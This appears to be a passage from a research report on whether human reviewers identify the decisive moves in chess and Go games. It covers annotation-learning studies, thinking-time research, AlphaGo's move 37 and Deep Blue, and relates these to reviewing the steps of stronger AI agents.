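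Some of the corrections concern where the decisive error occurred. In a game between Tartakower and Efim Bogoljubow, Alekhine was sure Black's rook move on move 46 was the fatal error. According to the engine Rybka, Black could still hold the game until move 51, when he moved the rook to the wrong square. Alekhine hadn't considered the saving alternative, and he seems to have decided the game was over and stopped looking for errors.

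The same thing happened in one of Alekhine's own games, a 1913 win over Jacques Mieses that Kingston discusses in *Analytical Corrections, Additions and Enhancements for My Best Games of Chess 1908-1937*. On move 31 Mieses, as White, defended with his rook. Alekhine thought this move lost but that White had no other defense. Rybka found a queen move after which Black can make no progress, and it still evaluated the position as level after searching overnight. If that evaluation is correct, the rook move that Alekhine treated as forced turned a draw into a loss.

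Kingston also reports that Alekhine tended to "analyze by result" in the best-games collection. He lists eight games, out of more than 200, in which Alekhine presented a win as the product of one long plan when it depended on a lapse by the opponent. In ten others, Alekhine overlooked ways for the defender to escape. Kingston suspects that Alekhine wrote the notes partly to promote himself, since he was looking for backers for a title match. That motive can't explain all the mistakes, because some of Alekhine's errors made his own play look worse. In one of his New York wins, he criticized his own queen move on move 24, which Rybka ranks as the best move.

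Most of the errors in the best-games collection were in side variations, not in the moves of the games. These errors are still a problem because annotators use side variations to compare a move with its alternatives, and a reviewer who misjudges the alternative will misjudge how much the actual move mattered.

These checks don't give an error rate. Kingston counted games that needed comment, rather than how many exclamation and question marks were right, and he decided himself which corrections were significant. Rybka 3 is also much weaker than today's engines. The evidence on how often annotators mark the wrong move is therefore still mostly anecdotal, even where an engine was used to check the annotations.

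### Turning symbols into comparisons

Wirth and Fürnkranz asked whether a chess program could learn from annotations. If the marks contain good information about chess, a program trained on them should play better.

A symbol has no natural numerical value, and "!" may not be worth the same to two annotators. But any annotator would rank "!?" above "??", so the marks can supply comparisons, which the researchers call preferences. In one of their examples, Black is in trouble on move 13, and the annotator marks a pawn move "?!" and a knight capture "??". The program records that the pawn move is better. It then plays out both moves, including any continuation the annotator suggested, and records a preference between the two resulting positions.

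This procedure needs two marked moves in the same position. If an annotator gives a move "!" and doesn't mark an alternative, there is nothing to compare it with. The 1.67 million annotated moves therefore yielded only 343,634 symbols with a marked alternative and, from those, 190,143 usable preferences, or about one for every nine annotated moves.

The program being trained was Cuckoo, a strong open-source engine. Its evaluation adds up 16 features of a position, such as the difference in material (the total value of each side's pieces), the safety of the kings and the activity of the rooks:

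h(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + w₁₆f₁₆(s)

Each f is a feature and each w is its weight. A preference for position s₁ over position s₂ requires h(s₁) > h(s₂), or equivalently

w₁(f₁(s₁) − f₁(s₂)) + … + w₁₆(f₁₆(s₁) − f₁₆(s₂)) > 0

A learning method called a ranking support vector machine then searches for weights that satisfy as many of these conditions as possible. It allows some violations, which is useful when annotators make mistakes.

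The learned function agreed with the annotators on 65.1% of the preferences held back from training. Cuckoo's original function, whose weights its programmer had set by hand, agreed 66.2% of the time. More flexible methods, which can combine features in complicated ways, reached 68.7%. Random guessing would give 50%.

The programs differed much more in how well they played. The program learned something about chess from the marks, but far less than its programmer already knew. The original Cuckoo reached a rating of 2966 in the researchers' tournament, and a version with random weights reached 2332. The versions that learned from annotations fell in between, all below 2650. By the Elo formula, the original would score more than 0.85 points per game against any of the versions that learned from annotations.

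Two functions that agree with annotators about equally often can therefore be more than 300 points apart in strength, so agreement with annotators is a poor measure of how well a program plays. The 65% agreement also shouldn't count as evidence that the marks are wrong, since a much stronger player's evaluation agreed only slightly more often.

Wirth and Fürnkranz found that fewer than 0.2% of the preferences directly contradicted each other, but three things make this weaker evidence that annotators agree. First, two preferences can only conflict if they compare the same moves in the same position, and most middlegame positions occur once. Second, annotators copy each other. Philip Sergeant complained in his book on Morphy that so many analysts borrowed without acknowledgment that he often couldn't trace a note to its source. Third, when one move had received conflicting symbols, the program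 ignored them before it formed any preferences. It would have ignored Morán's two verdicts on 7 d4 if someone had entered them as "!" and "?".

### Marks on moves and marks on positions

Annotators use a second set of symbols for positions, ranging from a decisive advantage for White, through equality, to a decisive advantage for Black. They use position marks to estimate who is ahead and by how much, and move marks to credit or blame a single move. The two can differ, since a brilliant move may only save a bad position, and a player who misses a checkmate may still be winning.

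Wirth and Fürnkranz (2014), in *Preference Learning from Annotated Game Databases*, trained Cuckoo on both kinds of marks. For position marks, they compared every pair of marked positions within the same game. They didn't compare positions across games because one annotator's "moderate advantage" may be another's "decisive advantage". Five positions with five different symbols give ten preferences, and the whole database produced 5.05 million position preferences.

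The programs that learned from move marks alone played much worse than those that learned from position marks, and adding move marks to position marks didn't help. This is the study's most interesting result for this report's question, because only the move marks assign credit to steps.

Even the programs trained on position marks didn't match the original Cuckoo. Their learned weights undervalued material. The researchers suggest this is because annotators only mark "interesting" positions, where the evaluation isn't entirely clear, and don't explain that a player who has lost a queen for nothing is losing. A fuller journal article, *On Learning From Game Annotations* (2015), gives the same explanation.

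An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose an annotator prefers a move that sacrifices a knight, worth three pawns, because it exposes the opponent's king. Compared with the quiet alternative, the sacrifice changes material by −3 and the king safety feature by +2. To agree with the annotator, the weights must satisfy

−3 × w(material) + 2 × w(king safety) > 0

so king safety has to count for more than 1.5 times as much as material. The preference is perfectly correct in that position. But if the training data contain many brilliant sacrifices and few of the far more common cases in which giving up a knight simply loses, the program will learn that knights are cheap.

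Wirth and Fürnkranz tested their explanation by adding the missing cases. They took each position that an annotator had marked as decisively lost for one side and randomly removed one of that side's pieces, other than a pawn or the king, which should make the position even worse. This added 3.41 million preferences, and the programs trained on them outperformed all the others but were still weaker than the original.

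They also added positions in which a player had resigned, ranking them beyond the most extreme symbol, but this brought no further improvement. The result is slightly awkward for their explanation, because resignations are another source of hopeless positions that annotators would find too dull to mark. One possible reason is that strong players often resign when they are about to be checkmated or are facing a lost ending, so the material may be nearly equal and the positions would teach the program little about the value of a knight.

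### Other explanations

The program had far fewer move marks than position marks to learn from, which is one reason the study doesn't establish that people are worse at judging moves than positions. The table gives the average number of preferences, in millions, that each share of the games produced.

| Share of games | From move marks | From position marks | From removed pieces | From resignations |
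|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 0.04 | 1.26 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 2.53 | 1.71 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 0.19 | 5.05 | 3.41 | 0.48 |

The smallest set of position preferences is more than twice as large as the full set of move preferences, so no comparison in the study uses equal amounts of data. The researchers answer that adding more position preferences had stopped helping, since 10% of the games worked about as well as all of them. But this only shows that half a million position preferences are enough. In the 2012 experiment, which used only move preferences, the programs were still improving as the amount of data increased, as one would expect if a shortage of data explains at least part of the difference.

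Cuckoo's simple evaluation is another difficulty. It is a weighted sum of 16 features, and two moves from the same position often lead to positions with nearly identical features. In the 2012 data, the feature for castling didn't differ in 85% of the comparisons, and one of the features for bishops didn't differ in 99.7%. Positions from different stages of a game usually differ much more. Even if an annotator identified every decisive move correctly, the weighted sum might be unable to represent what made those moves good. The flexible methods agreed with the annotators slightly more often, which fits this explanation, but the researchers couldn't easily test how well those methods played in the engine.

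It is also unclear how much of the judgment was human. Many of the annotators in a 2012 database had access to engines stronger than any grandmaster. An annotator for Mongoose Press, a chess publisher, describes guiding an engine through the critical variations of some games and running a quick "blunder check" on others. If that was common, many of the symbols reflect an engine's evaluation of positions that a person chose, and the quality of the symbols isn't evidence about unaided reviewers.

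An earlier experiment avoids some of these problems. Gomboc, Buro and Marsland (2005), in *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance*, used 649,698 position marks from *Chess Informant*, a series that covers important games. Their games date from 1966 to 2002, so most of the marks come from a time when engines were no match for the annotators. They first measured how often an engine called Crafty and the annotators put two positions in the same order. Their measure is Kendall's tau:

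τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Tau rose from 0.21 when Crafty looked one half-move ahead to 0.64 when it looked ten ahead. Leaving out ties, the share of pairs in the same order rose from 63% to 88%. As the engine searched more deeply, it came closer to verdicts the annotators had written long before the experiment. This is good evidence that strong players can judge where a game stands.

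Gomboc and colleagues then set 11 of Crafty's weights to arbitrary values and adjusted them to increase tau. With the arbitrary weights, the program scored 2% in 400 games against the normal version. After 300 rounds of adjustment, it scored 51%. The bishop and knight values began at half a pawn each and rose to about 2.85 pawns, close to the 3 that Crafty's programmer had chosen.

So position marks can teach a program what a knight is worth, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that annotators leave this information out. Differences between the two experiments could explain their conflicting results. Gomboc and colleagues compared positions from different games, where the material varies more, and let Crafty search a little before evaluating each position. They also left the other weights at sensible values. The later study may have failed as much because it compared positions only within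 a game as because of what annotators find interesting. Removing pieces would have helped in either case, because it teaches the value of material directly.

Their results also confirm that agreement with experts is an imperfect target. Tau kept rising after round 300, but the program's score fell to 45% by round 500 before recovering to about 50%. The developers of Deep Thought, the predecessor of the engine that beat Kasparov in 1997, had similarly found that when they tuned it to choose the same moves as grandmasters, it played best before agreement reached its maximum.

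### What a missing mark means

Even if every mark is correct, the choice of what to mark can mislead a learner. When annotators in *Chess Informant* judged that one side had a decisive advantage, they placed the symbol after that side's move 99% of the time, for both White and Black. Gomboc and colleagues point out that a program could learn from this habit that having the next move is a disadvantage.

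The symbols were also unevenly distributed. About 36% of the marks indicated a decisive advantage for one side, and only 17% indicated equality. When the researchers started from Crafty's normal weights and trained on a random sample, the program heavily overvalued the safety of its own king and ignored the opponent's. After 125 rounds of training, it scored only 34% in 60 games against the normal version. The researchers then built a balanced sample, with the same number of positions for each symbol and each side to move. The distorted king-safety weights disappeared, and the program scored around 50% in most later matches. The researchers had also shortened the searches, which may explain part of the improvement, but the problem seems to have come mainly from which positions the annotators had marked.

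Unmarked steps are harder to deal with. In the imaginary game from the previous section, most annotators would leave both the quiet move at step A and the obvious but essential recapture at step D unmarked. If a program treats a missing mark as a score of zero, it will learn that these two moves matter equally little. Wirth and Fürnkranz avoided this error by using only marked moves and positions, but this left the obvious cases out of their training data.

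Annotators can also leave a move unmarked because they think the game is already decided, as with Mieses's rook move, or because they don't understand the move, which may be what happened with Hübner's 27th and 30th moves. In statistical terms, the marks are not missing at random, because whether a move gets one depends on the move itself and on what the reviewer could see. People who label the steps of language agents face the same difficulty, as a later section describes.

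Annotators' reasons for leaving moves unmarked probably change as the players get stronger relative to them. A grandmaster annotating a club game usually leaves a move unmarked because it needs no comment, while a club player annotating an engine's game will more often do so because they missed the move's point. The two sets of annotations could look the same, with only a few moves marked in each.

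One remedy is to have reviewers record which steps they examined but could not judge. Chess annotators have an "unclear" symbol, at least for positions, but they use it inconsistently. Gomboc and colleagues write that in *Chess Informant* it probably means that neither side has a clear advantage, while elsewhere it may mean that the annotator can't or won't give a verdict. They left positions marked with it out of their data.

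## Do people notice decisive moments and blame the right decision?

An annotator who marks the wrong move may not have noticed that another move mattered, or may have noticed it and still blamed something else. Researchers have studied noticing and assigning blame separately. They study noticing through chess clocks, because how players divide their limited time among moves shows which decisions they take seriously. There is much less evidence on how well people work out afterwards which decision caused the result.

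### What players spend their time on

Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested whether players think longer when thinking is worth more. They took 12.5 million games from Lichess and ran Stockfish on the positions at two depths. A search one half-move deep stands in for a player who moves at a glance, and a search 15 half-moves deep stands in for careful thought. The value of thinking is then

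benefit = V(s, deep search's move) − V(s, shallow search's move)

Both evaluations come from the deep search, which the researchers treat as the truth. In one of their examples, the shallow search chooses to take a pawn with Black's queen. The deep search finds that White could then sacrifice a rook and force checkmate, and that Black can prevent this by offering to exchange queens. The benefit of thinking is large here because the new move avoids the checkmate. The benefit is zero when both searches choose the same move.

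This is close to uplift, if the shallow search stands in for the ordinary player and play afterwards is very strong. In the imaginary game with steps A to D, the obvious recapture at D has the largest gap but no benefit, because even a shallow search recaptures. The difficult move at B has a benefit of 0.40 if the shallow search picks the second-best move.

In Howard's *A Check for Rational Inattention* (2023), players thought longer when the benefit was larger. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero, which is substantial given that an average move took about 10 seconds. In one-minute games, the difference was 0.67 seconds.

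Thinking time rose most steeply at small benefits and followed the square root of the benefit better than the benefit itself. On a square-root curve, doubling the benefit adds only about 40% to the extra time. Players therefore seem better at sensing that something is at stake than how much is at stake.

Stronger players matched their thinking time more closely to the benefit of thinking, but Russek and colleagues call the difference modest. They also calculated the rank correlation between thinking time and benefit for each player in each game. The averages mostly lie between about 0.1 and 0.2, even for strong players. Ties among the many moves with a benefit of exactly zero probably lower these figures. Still, thinking time is a poor guide to where thought was valuable within a single game.

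One reason is that players can't know the benefit until they have done the thinking. Russek and colleagues therefore calculated an expected benefit. For each of the five moves that the shallow search rates highest, they assumed the player's belief about the move's value is a bell curve centered on the shallow evaluation. The curve is wide if the deep search will change that evaluation a lot. The expected benefit is the average gain from switching to whichever move turns out best, and it predicted thinking times better than the actual benefit did.

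In one position, the shallow search slightly prefers a king move to several others, and the deep search finds that only the king move stops White's plan. The actual benefit of searching deeper is zero because the shallow choice happened to be right. But a person choosing among moves that look about equally good would often choose wrongly, so the king move probably has large uplift. Across positions where the actual benefit was zero, players still thought longer when the expected benefit was higher. The expected benefit does include some information the players lacked, because the width of each curve comes from the deep search.

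### Close choices also take time

Players also slow down when the choice hardly matters. Barthelemy (2025), in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, studied a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns into one of 960 starting arrangements, which makes memorized openings useless. He measured the difficulty of a decision by the evaluation gap, in centipawns:

difficulty = log₂(1 + e^(−gap/10))

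Two equally good moves give a difficulty of 1 bit. A gap of 10 centipawns gives 0.45 bits, and a very large gap gives almost 0 bits. Barthelemy added up these values over the opening moves and found that people's average thinking time rose with the total. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, similarly found that players in professional tournaments spent more time when the two best moves were harder to tell apart.

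This need not contradict Russek and colleagues, because a small gap between moves and a large benefit can both make a decision feel difficult. At step A, two moves are almost equally good, and a player may spend minutes on a choice worth 0.01. At step B, the player may spend the same time on a choice worth 0.40. At step D, the player recaptures in a second, although any other move would lose. Thinking time shows how difficult a decision seemed to the player, which is different from how much depended on it.

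Barthelemy's formula isn't a reliable measure of perceived difficulty either, because a move can be much better than its rivals and still be hard to find. In the 2023 world championship game from his earlier work, Ding Liren faced a position where the best move was 77 centipawns better than the second best. The formula predicts that a grandmaster would prefer the best move to the second best more than 99.9% of the time, but Ding played neither.

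Howard asked whether players give their moves the right amount of time. An extra second usually improves the current move a little, but leaves one second less for later moves. If a player divides the time optimally, these two effects on the chance of winning cancel out. Howard estimated both from Lichess games with time limits between 15 seconds and 15 minutes. For weaker players who were short of time, the extra second lowered their chance of winning overall. They sped up when they had less time, but not by enough.

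Howard detected no departure from the optimum among the best players, which doesn't prove there was none. When Lichess warned players with a beep and a change of color that their clock was low, they moved faster and made larger mistakes on average. Howard considers this consistent with an improvement, since many of them had been spending too long. Weaker players reacted more strongly to the warning. The test concerns average time, so it doesn't show whether players chose the right moves to think about. But it suggests that a long think by a weaker player is sometimes indecision.

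### Why slower moves are often worse

In elite chess tournaments, players' slower moves tend to be worse than their faster ones, which is not what one might expect if people think longest where thinking helps most. Sunde and colleagues found this by analyzing more than 215,000 moves from about 3,600 games between players rated at least 2500. They compared moves by the same player within the same game and left out each player's first 15 moves, which often come from memory.

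In classical games, which give each player at least two hours, players were 2.3 percentage points less likely to choose Stockfish's top move for each extra minute they spent. The figure was still 1.8 points after the researchers adjusted for the gap, the time left on the clock and the number of positions the engine had to search. The decline was fairly steady from the fastest tenth of moves to the slowest, so instant recaptures alone can't explain it. The pattern was similar in faster games when the researchers compared moves played under the same time limits.

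The explanation is that players choose to think longer about the moves they find hard. In an invented example, a player in an easy position finds the best move 90% of the time after one minute and 92% after ten. In a hard position, the figures are 30% and 50%. A sensible player moves after one minute in the easy position and thinks for ten in the hard one. Quick moves then succeed 90% of the time and slow ones 50%, even though thinking longer raised the chance of success in the hard position from 30% to 50%.

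Adjusting for the engine's workload doesn't remove this effect, because a position that is simple for an engine can be hard for a person. Difficulty also varies between players. A player who sees the idea at once moves, while one who doesn't keeps looking and is still more likely to go wrong. Sunde and colleagues attribute the remaining association to this perceived difficulty.

Elite players' quick moves aren't always obvious, though. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter, 2020) compared such players with an engine restricted to roughly human strength. The players' faster moves differed from that engine's choices more often than their slower moves did, but a much stronger engine rated the faster moves higher.

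To test whether more time improves moves, researchers need differences in time that don't depend on how hard the position is. Howard used the different time limits and found that more time led to better moves. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, compared how 20 grandmasters played against the same opponents in slow and very fast games at Wijk aan Zee in 1998 and 1999. An engine found a better alternative to 20% of their moves in the slow games and 27% in the fast ones. The average size of these errors rose from 0.98 to 1.45 pawns.

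Vidulich and Tsang also examined 11 world championship matches involving seven champions. Players made more errors, but smaller ones, when they spent longer on a move. They made the fewest errors on moves played in under a minute, but those errors were usually worth more than a pawn. One explanation is that a player who doesn't notice a danger sees no reason to stop and think. If so, some of the worst mistakes happen when the player fails to recognize an important moment, and a reviewer who checked only the moves that took longest would miss them.

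However, players made some of those fast moves because they were short of time. They had to complete 40 moves in two and a half hours, and they made about a third of moves 36 to 40 in under a minute. Quick moves in that stretch were much worse than earlier quick moves. So some of the large errors were by players who may have sensed the danger but had no time to deal with it.

### Predicting errors from the position

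Most of these studies define a good move by an engine's estimate. Anderson and colleagues studied solved endings, so they could use the correct result instead. They asked whether a player's rating, the time available or the difficulty of the position best predicts a blunder. They had 24.6 million decisions from three-minute online games and 880,000 from games between top players, and included only positions where a blunder was possible.

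Difficulty was clearly the strongest predictor. The basic measure of difficulty uses the number of legal moves and how many of them are blunders, and the researchers also looked at what could happen on later moves. Their simple model of error rates, described earlier, shows how much the position matters. With 30 legal moves, amateurs go wrong almost 300 times as often when 29 of the moves are blunders as when only one is. In the harder position, they go wrong only about three times as often as strong tournament players.

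Time might matter more in other settings, since everyone in the online games was in a hurry. But the result is encouraging for locating decisive steps. If errors depend mostly on the position, we should be able to identify many of the places where people go wrong without knowing much about the player. A sound move also helps most where people usually blunder.

Anderson and colleagues could count the blunders by looking them up in a tablebase, but a reviewer who relies on their own judgment may think that most of the 29 losing moves are good. To that reviewer, the position looks easy, and the one sound move looks like an arbitrary choice among many.

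### Blame after a delayed result

Thinking times show what players sensed before they moved, but not which decisions they blamed afterwards. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studies how people change their decisions after a long sequence of choices ends badly. It is hard to tell which earlier actions produced a late reward or failure, a difficulty that reinforcement learning researchers call the credit assignment problem.

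The experiment used data from 26 participants, who each played six scored games of a simulated naval battle. Each participant divided five aircraft between defending their own aircraft carrier and attacking the enemy's. They made one decision a minute for up to seven minutes and had 30 seconds to make each one. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend, and another recommended how many to send to attack. An aircraft stayed active for at most two minutes and couldn't return, so early decisions limited later ones.

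Participants could see a running score, but the consequences of a decision might only appear several minutes later. At the end of the game, a message gave the final score and displayed any negative score as zero.

Defense timing affected the score most. The best results came from sending defenders late and a few at a time, while the defense adviser tended to recommend sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. Attack timing mattered less. Yet after a game with a displayed score of zero, participants who had attacked early often attacked later in the next, even when they kept the same overall strategy. After a positive score, they were more likely to keep attacking early. A test of whether the result influenced these changes gave p = 0.002.

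Participants also changed their defense, and those who had followed the defense adviser's approach often switched strategy after a bad game. Participants tended to become more cautious after very bad results than after very good ones, which took them away from the late, gradual defense that scored best. Parakh and Feigh conclude that people often did not identify the decisions that had caused the failure and corrected something less important instead.

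The researchers do not report how often this happened. They infer misplaced blame from what participants changed in the next game, but a participant may change the timing of an attack without believing that the timing caused the defeat. Aircraft held back from an attack remain available for defense, so a participant who correctly blamed the defense could reasonably attack later. After each game, the researchers also asked whether either adviser had made a completely incorrect suggestion, but they have not analyzed those answers.

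It is also unclear which decisions were to blame. Scores were lower in the harder games, so some failures probably owed more to a strong enemy than to any choice by the participant. Parakh and Feigh acknowledge that the strategy they call best is only the one that scored best in these games. They judged errors against a sequence of recommendations from games that the AI advisers had played without people. Once a participant made a different choice, the battle changed, and so did the advisers' recommendations.

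The sample is also small. The 26 participants played six games each, which gives at most 130 pairs of consecutive games, and pairs from the same person aren't independent. The experiment is modest evidence that people correct the wrong thing after a delayed failure. It can't separate the effect of knowing the result from the difficulty of analyzing a long sequence. Separating them would require showing different reviewers the same trajectory with different endings.

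### Judging one's own decisions

In the studies of thinking time and blame, people were responding to their own decisions, made at their own level of skill. They knew what they had intended, which alternatives they had considered and where they had felt unsure. Pride can distort such judgments, as some of Alekhine's notes suggest. But reviewing a stronger agent's work is harder, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the agent's alternatives and may not recognize the good ones.

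The agent's thinking time would also be an unreliable guide, because it reflects what is difficult for the agent. Elite players often find good moves quickly, and a much stronger agent may need almost no time for a step that the reviewer would never have found. A reviewer who also misses the danger that the step avoided won't be able to tell from the agent's speed or their own reaction that the step was important.

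## Moves that strong players misread

A famous case of experts judging a stronger agent comes from Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Professionals commented on the games live, so we know what they thought of some moves before anyone knew who would win.

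### AlphaGo's move 37

AlphaGo played its 37th move in the second game on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones on the fourth line. Professionals avoided this kind of move because it lets the opponent take a lot of territory along the side. One commentator called it very strange, and another thought it was a mistake. According to a forum comment in *What was so great about Move 37*, the commentator Michael Redmond automatically moved the stone to where he "knew" it should be. Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost five games to an earlier version of AlphaGo, found the move odd at first and then beautiful.

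The experts noticed the move immediately but had trouble judging it. Later analysis supports AlphaGo's choice. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) checked the game with KataGo, a newer program, which would have played the same move after one exchange of moves.

That makes it a good move, but not necessarily a decisive one. Google DeepMind calls it "pivotal" and says it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, which is an estimate of how likely a human was to choose it. If p is that probability, then

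uplift = (1 − p) × (value of move 37 − average value of the moves people would have chosen)

The first factor is practically 1, so the uplift depends on the second, which the 1 in 10,000 figure doesn't measure. If the usual moves would have left AlphaGo's chances of winning at 0.58 instead of 0.60, the uplift is 0.02, however few people would have found the move. KataGo's agreement doesn't show how large the uplift was either, since a program will choose the best move even when the second best is almost as good.

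Reports from the day of the game differ on where Lee lost it. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) attributes the loss to middle-game play in the center. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, connects move 37 to two earlier moves that drew less attention. AlphaGo had played move 15 much sooner than professionals usually do and added to it with move 29, and in his account move 37 made the whole plan work.

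The commentators also had trouble telling who was ahead. According to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016), AlphaGo estimated from about midway through the game that it was very likely to win, while the professionals couldn't tell who was leading. In the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a viewer who tuned in around move 150 reported that a commentator with the top professional rank saw almost no mistakes by Lee. The match rules ruled out draws, so under perfect play one side must be winning from the start. Lee could have lost without making a mistake only if that side was AlphaGo's. It is more likely that he made mistakes the commentator couldn't see.

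Fan Hui and two top Chinese professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, later spent months on the games. Garlock (2016) notes in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* that their commentaries include AlphaGo's own assessments during play, so the reviewers no longer had to judge for themselves who was winning. By 2017 the company was also less inclined to single out one move, writing that AlphaGo's greatest strength was "not any one move or sequence" (Google DeepMind, 2017).

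The same question arises for Lee's only win, in the fourth game. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) reports that AlphaGo held a strong position until Lee played a brilliant move 78, which AlphaGo followed with a mistake at move 79. If AlphaGo was ahead and had an adequate reply, it lost its advantage at move 79, even though players remember move 78. Lee's move would then have mattered because this opponent couldn't handle it. Tal's knight sacrifice against Botvinnik worked in much the same way.

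Lee won one of these five games, so the skill gap was fairly small by the standards of chess. Even today, the best Go players seem closer in strength to Go programs than the best chess players are to chess engines. In *Go Lives*, Lantz describes a 2026 match in which Shin Jinseo, with a two-stone handicap, lost the first game to KataGo and won the next two. Three games are not much evidence, but the experts who misjudged move 37 were probably not hopelessly outclassed.

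### What Kasparov saw in Deep Blue

In May 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a six-game match to the IBM computer Deep Blue by 3½ to 2½. He won the first game. Deep Blue was in a hopeless position near the end of that game when it made a rook move that seemed to have no purpose. Its operators resigned a move later.

Nate Silver tells the story of this move in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). Kasparov and his assistants found that the more natural move also lost, though only after a long sequence. They concluded that Deep Blue must have calculated that far ahead and rejected the natural move. But Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told Silver that a programming fault had kept the machine from choosing a move, so it played one at random.

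People often repeat this story as an explanation of the whole match, but its three claims are not equally well supported. The best supported is that a fault produced the move, because it comes from Campbell, who helped build the machine, although he was speaking about 15 years later. It is plausible that Kasparov saw deep calculation in the move, but this rests on accounts from his own side. The claim that this impression then affected his play in the second game is Silver's interpretation, and nobody can check it.

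If the first two claims are right, Kasparov noticed the move but misjudged its importance and explained it wrongly. It wasn't decisive by any of the three measures, since Deep Blue's position was lost whatever it played. His reasoning wasn't foolish, because when a much stronger agent does something that looks pointless, the most likely explanation is often that the reviewer has missed something. A reviewer who always assumes this will usually be right, but will never report a fault. Kasparov was stronger than most people who will review agents, yet an outsider who called this move senseless would have been more accurate.

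In the second game, Kasparov expected Deep Blue to attack his pawns with its queen on move 36. It exchanged pawns instead and then placed a bishop where it shut down his counterplay. Kasparov considered this too subtle for a machine. He suggested that a person might have intervened and asked for the computer's records, which IBM later published. *Some questions after move 37* (2016) compares this dispute with the reaction to AlphaGo and remarks that such an accusation would have been absurd by then. People no longer doubted that a computer could produce such a move, as they had in 1997, and instead found it hard to believe that a person could. Observers' explanations depended on their beliefs about machines as much as on the move itself.

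Kasparov resigned that game on move 45. By the next day, analysts had found a queen move that seemed to force a draw by endless checks. If they were right, Deep Blue had spoiled a winning position with a careless king move on move 44, and Kasparov then gave up half a point by resigning. In terms of the evaluation from Deep Blue's side:

- the king move lowered it from 1 to 0.5;
- the resignation raised it from 0.5 to 1.

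These would be the two largest changes in the second half of the game, and apparently neither player noticed them at the board. Kasparov had correctly judged moves 36 and 37 to be strong, but he seems to have concluded from them that the machine wouldn't allow a simple draw, so he didn't look hard enough for one. Discussion of the game still centers on move 36.

### Finding the turning point between two engines

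Experts can now ask an engine for help, which greatly changes the task. Matthew Sadler, an English grandmaster, has spent years annotating games between engines far stronger than he is. In *Tigran Petrosian's engine-like wisdom!* (2021), he works through a game between Leela and Stockfish. Leela, as White, had more space and a lasting advantage, but Stockfish defended and eventually drew.

Sadler first noticed that something had happened from Stockfish's evaluation, which favored White by 1.11 pawns on move 21 but by only 0.16 on move 35. Going through the moves in between, he found that the evaluation fell to 0.32 when Stockfish, as Black, advanced a pawn on move 26. The move captured nothing and threatened very little, and another fan of engine chess wrote to him that it seemed to have changed nothing. Leela's evaluation stayed at about the same level for many moves, so a reviewer who had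 consulted only Leela would have had no reason to stop at move 26.

Sadler then had to work out what the pawn move did, so he tried leaving it out:

1. Black could offer to exchange rooks immediately. White gives a check with the queen and then takes the rook, and Black's recapture opens a file down which the white queen invades.
2. Black could first move the king away from the check. That leaves a pawn on the kingside short of protection, and White's attack there breaks through.
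3. With the pawn advanced, Black can offer the exchange and recapture with that pawn, which keeps the file closed. The king can stay where it is.

The pawn move therefore allowed Black to exchange a pair of rooks. To explain why this matters, Sadler cites Tigran Petrosian, a world champion known for his defense, who said that the main trouble in a cramped position is often inactive rooks. Exchanging a pair reduces this problem for the defender.

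But an earlier king move may deserve more attention than the pawn move. As an earlier section explained, a good move can't raise the value of a position, so if White's advantage really disappeared, one of White's own moves must have lost it. Leela, playing White, made a quiet king move one move before the rook maneuver that preceded the pawn advance. Stockfish's first choice for White there was a rook move that would have temporarily prevented the pawn advance. In one of Sadler's trial games, another engine chose the rook move and went on to beat Stockfish, and his own copy of Leela switched to it after a long search. Sadler doesn't claim that the rook move wins for White, and he calls his tests imperfect because he ran them on weaker hardware.

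On the Lichess curve, the change from 1.1 pawns to 0.32 lowers White's winning chances from 0.60 to 0.53. That is a modest drop for a turning point, and Stockfish might have drawn anyway. Sadler points out that a person would have found the position very hard to defend, so how decisive the step was again depends on who plays the rest of the game.

In this example, the engine did most of the locating and judging, and Sadler supplied the explanation. He told Derek Metcalf in The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves* that engines bring out the key points of a position "but never the actual key point itself". His general approach to finding it, which is slow even for a grandmaster, is to run many engine games from the same position under different conditions and look for what the successful ones have in common, such as an early exchange of queens.

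### Surprising moves and quiet ones

Reviewers notice a surprising move because it conflicts with what they expected. Move 37 and the random rook move in Deep Blue's first game both attracted attention for this reason. Reviewers need to know roughly what a normal move looks like, but they don't need to understand the agent's move. Surprise is therefore a decent indicator that p is low, but a poor indicator of how much the move was worth.

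A quiet move looks like one the reviewer might have played, or like a small waste of time. Its effect may appear only 20 moves later, when the reviewer has a more obvious event to credit. *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan Hui's commentary on a game that AlphaGo played against itself, includes both an eye-catching move and a quiet one. Fan writes that White's 20th move will immediately catch any Go player's eye, and he assures readers that it isn't a misprint. Black's 13th move is a simple block that professionals would consider soft. Most of them would probably have passed over it without a commentator who had studied the game closely.

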